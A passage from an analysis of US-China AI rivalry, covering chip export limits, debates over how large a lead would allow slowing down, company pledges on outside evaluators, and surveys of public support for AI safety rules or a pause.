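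Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American commerce department tightened its chip limits by restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the most advanced China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to develop their own. He thought those companies were probably many years behind.

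China's foreign ministry called the rules a typical case of economic coercion, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day before Trump arrived. China has the means to retaliate because it dominates the supply of rare earths and other minerals that the technology industry needs. CNN cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Chinese rare earth exports to the United States were still about 75% below their level before China restricted them, despite a trade agreement the previous year.

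The chip limits are good evidence that rivalry shapes AI policy, but they don't hand decisions to AI. They may indirectly make that more or less likely, and theory doesn't settle which. A larger American lead might make Washington confident enough to slow down. In the AI Futures Project's successful role-play, it also gave China a reason to accept a deal. But a country that is behind and sees its chances shrinking may take more risks.

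Dario Amodei argued for a large lead in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so they should keep that margin as wide as possible. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research centre GovAI, describes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. None of them had a clear answer. Qian argues that the obstacle is mostly psychological. Chinese models consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the previous year, yet Americans continued to describe China as catching up or about to win.

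In Qian's view, they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. They also worry about advantages that benchmarks might not capture. If no lead ever feels safe, a plan to get further ahead and then slow down never leads to slowing down. This is a serious problem for a coordinated handoff, because better evidence about the rival might not reassure anyone. However, Qian is describing conversations and public debate, and the officials who would decide may have privately settled on how large a lead is enough. There is also a practical reason for their caution, which is that a lead of a few months may be real but too short to test a dangerous system properly.

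### Company pledges

AI companies were quicker to match each other's promises. In the same essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for competitors to do the same. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon pledged to match this. The exchange shows that a leader can sometimes get a rival to follow by going first, which is what Kokotajlo hopes American regulation would do with China. But it is weak evidence of how states would behave. The companies operate under the same courts, can admit the same evaluators and hire each other's staff, and a company that loses the race may lose its investors' money without facing an invasion. Letting evaluators in is also a smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down, and neither company promised to keep particular decisions away from its own AI systems.

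### What the public wants and what forecasters expect

Americans mostly say they would accept slower progress in return for safety. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published that October, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for a prohibition. People may also answer differently when a question mentions losing to China. Neither question was about letting AI make government decisions, which an anxious public might oppose even if it happened slowly.

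Public opinion in China is harder to gauge. After an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, researchers in Beijing surveyed 566 people across China. About 27% supported a pause of at least six months, while more than 90% wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework for large models. The survey is now old, and its sample was small and unrepresentative. Taken at face value, it suggests more support for rules than for stopping, a preference Xi also expresses when he speaks about AI. Public opinion probably constrains his government less than it constrains Trump's, so a shift in American opinion would affect the odds of an agreement more than a shift in Chinese opinion.

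The Democrats won the midterm elections in November and will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded to Alexandr Wang's essay by calling for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But CNN reports that Democrats also want stricter controls on technology exports after a scandal over suspected Chinese spying at Nvidia. If Congress wants both, the US government could become more willing to slow AI development, but China could be less likely to trust an American offer to do so.

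Han Lin, the China director of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told CNN that he was advising American clients with requests for Beijing to make them soon. He called the December summit in Miami the last chance before conditions changed. His advice was about business, but the same timetable would apply to a written version of the Shenzhen understanding. Plan A puts the chance of something like its own deal at 5–20%, but that deal demands far more than a definition of a "major" military action, so the narrower text should be easier to get. It would still have to pass through two military bureaucracies that had not yet finished a memorandum on preventing accidents.
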